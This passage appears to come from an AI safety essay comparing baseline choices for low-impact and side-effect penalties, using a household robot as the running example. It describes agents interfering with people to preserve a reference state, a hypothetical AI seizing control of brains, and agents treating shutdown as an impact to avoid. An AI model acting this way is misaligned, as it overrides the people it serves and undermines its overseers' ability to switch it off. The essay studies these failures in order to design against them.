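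The mug is different because the robot can stop the owner from taking it. Under the starting-state baseline, $V_1^*$ is 0 on a day when the owner wants the mug, and only Guard achieves this. With no slack, the robot blocks her. With a slack of 1, it chooses Tidy on those days and breaks the vase on the others, as it did with a threshold of −1. Slack changes the reference from the room as it was to the least-changed room the robot could bring about, and the robot may have to interfere to bring that room about.

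This makes the result depend on how capable the robot is. If it is too slow to reach the table before the owner, $V_1^*$ is −1, and a robot with no slack chooses Tidy. With faster motors, $V_1^*$ rises to 0 and the same robot guards the mug. A fixed threshold of 0 gives the same two results, because TLO falls back on the least harmful option when no plan reaches the threshold. The strict ordering of Skalse and colleagues would do the same.

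*low impact versus low side effects* describes a more extreme version of this danger, in which the designer chooses a desirable world as the baseline, such as one without cancer, but can't be sure the AI can get close to it. If it can't, it trades off different ways of being far from that world, and people might not like or understand the trade-off. In the essay's deliberately simple example, the easiest way to get closer is to take control of everyone's brain, which is penalized on only a few of the variables the AI measures.

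Slack can also make the side-effect objective useless. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that an agent often can't keep the starting state reachable, because some changes are irreversible. In Sushi, the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so a simple measure of whether it could return gave every policy the maximum penalty, and the agent left the sushi alone. With that measure, every policy has the value $V_1^*$, so slack would admit all of them and the task objective would determine which one the agent chooses. The agent would have no incentive to interfere with the sushi or to protect anything else.

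### Baselines in recent designs

Newer work has mostly changed other parts of the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three baselines and chooses stepwise inaction, partly because an agent that does nothing then receives no penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and replaces the fixed weight with one the system adjusts as it runs, which gives guarantees on how often violations occur. The weight then behaves more like a limit, but how much the guarantees mean still depends on the scores that define a violation.

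*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closer to TLO. Its design ranks five objectives and enforces the order with large gaps between their weights. Low impact comes fourth, just above the task. The impact term averages how much an action changes the agent's expectations about a set of auxiliary goals. Its baseline is a symbolic "inaction", which the agent can't choose and which by definition leaves the world unchanged.

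That definition suits a world where nothing happens by itself. With an owner in the room, things change even when the agent does nothing, and the term would also count changes that the agent expected her to make. Nayebi proves that the best policy in the one-step version has an impact of exactly 0. In the mug example, requiring an impact of 0 relative to an unchanged world led to Guard.

A commenter on Krakovna's post raised another risk of comparing each step with the current state. An agent that is running and could avoid being switched off would count a shutdown as a large change. Nayebi's design partly protects against this, because it ranks deference to people and a working off switch above low impact.

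Computed baselines also need a good model of the agent's environment. In the 2018 gridworld experiments, a perfect simulator supplied the outcomes of doing nothing. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures are still limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require states the agent can observe, and advanced agents work in settings nobody can fully observe.

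### Harms that people specify

The designer can avoid computing a baseline by specifying the harms directly. The objective used for most of the cluttered-room examples did this by subtracting a point for each object the robot knocked over. The owner's mug is never counted, so a threshold of 0 gives the robot no reason to stop her.

However, the objective has to refer to what the robot does. If it subtracts a point for every broken vase in the room, a robot with a threshold of 0 will try to prevent the owner from throwing out an old one. Counting only the robot's own accidents requires a judgement about who caused each one, which is easy when the robot bumps into a vase but harder when it moves a chair and someone trips over it an hour later. Deciding whether the robot caused that fall means asking what would have happened without the robot.

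Naming harms also requires the long list of harms that low-impact agents were meant to make unnecessary. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty for one specified harm among AI agents based on language models. The agents could do favours for one another, and some of these favours harmed a team that wasn't present. Penalising such favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases designed to tempt the agents into it. It also reduced the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. The paper also tests an automatic check that traced broken tests to the exact code responsible. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. The check identifies counterfactually which change broke a test, so it compares outcomes as a baseline does, but only for harms that a test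 can detect.

Saisubramanian and colleagues let the agent learn the penalty from human feedback, such as approving an action, correcting it or demonstrating a better one. They note that measures based on a baseline may also penalise good side effects, because they ignore human preferences. With feedback, nobody has to write the list beforehand, and the owner can just not object when the mug moves. But the agent learns only from situations that come up during training. The method also covers only side effects that appear immediately after an action, so delayed harm is a problem, as it is for the stepwise baseline.

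Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Be Considerate*, judge an agent's impact by the future rewards that others in the environment can expect. Guarding the mug would then count as harm, because it makes the owner worse off. The designer no longer has to list objects, but the agent needs an estimate of what other people want. The designer would also have to set a threshold for how well off those people should be. Setting it at the level they would have reached without the robot would bring back the inaction baseline. If it were lower, the robot could make them worse off, down to that level, whenever doing so helped it deliver another box.
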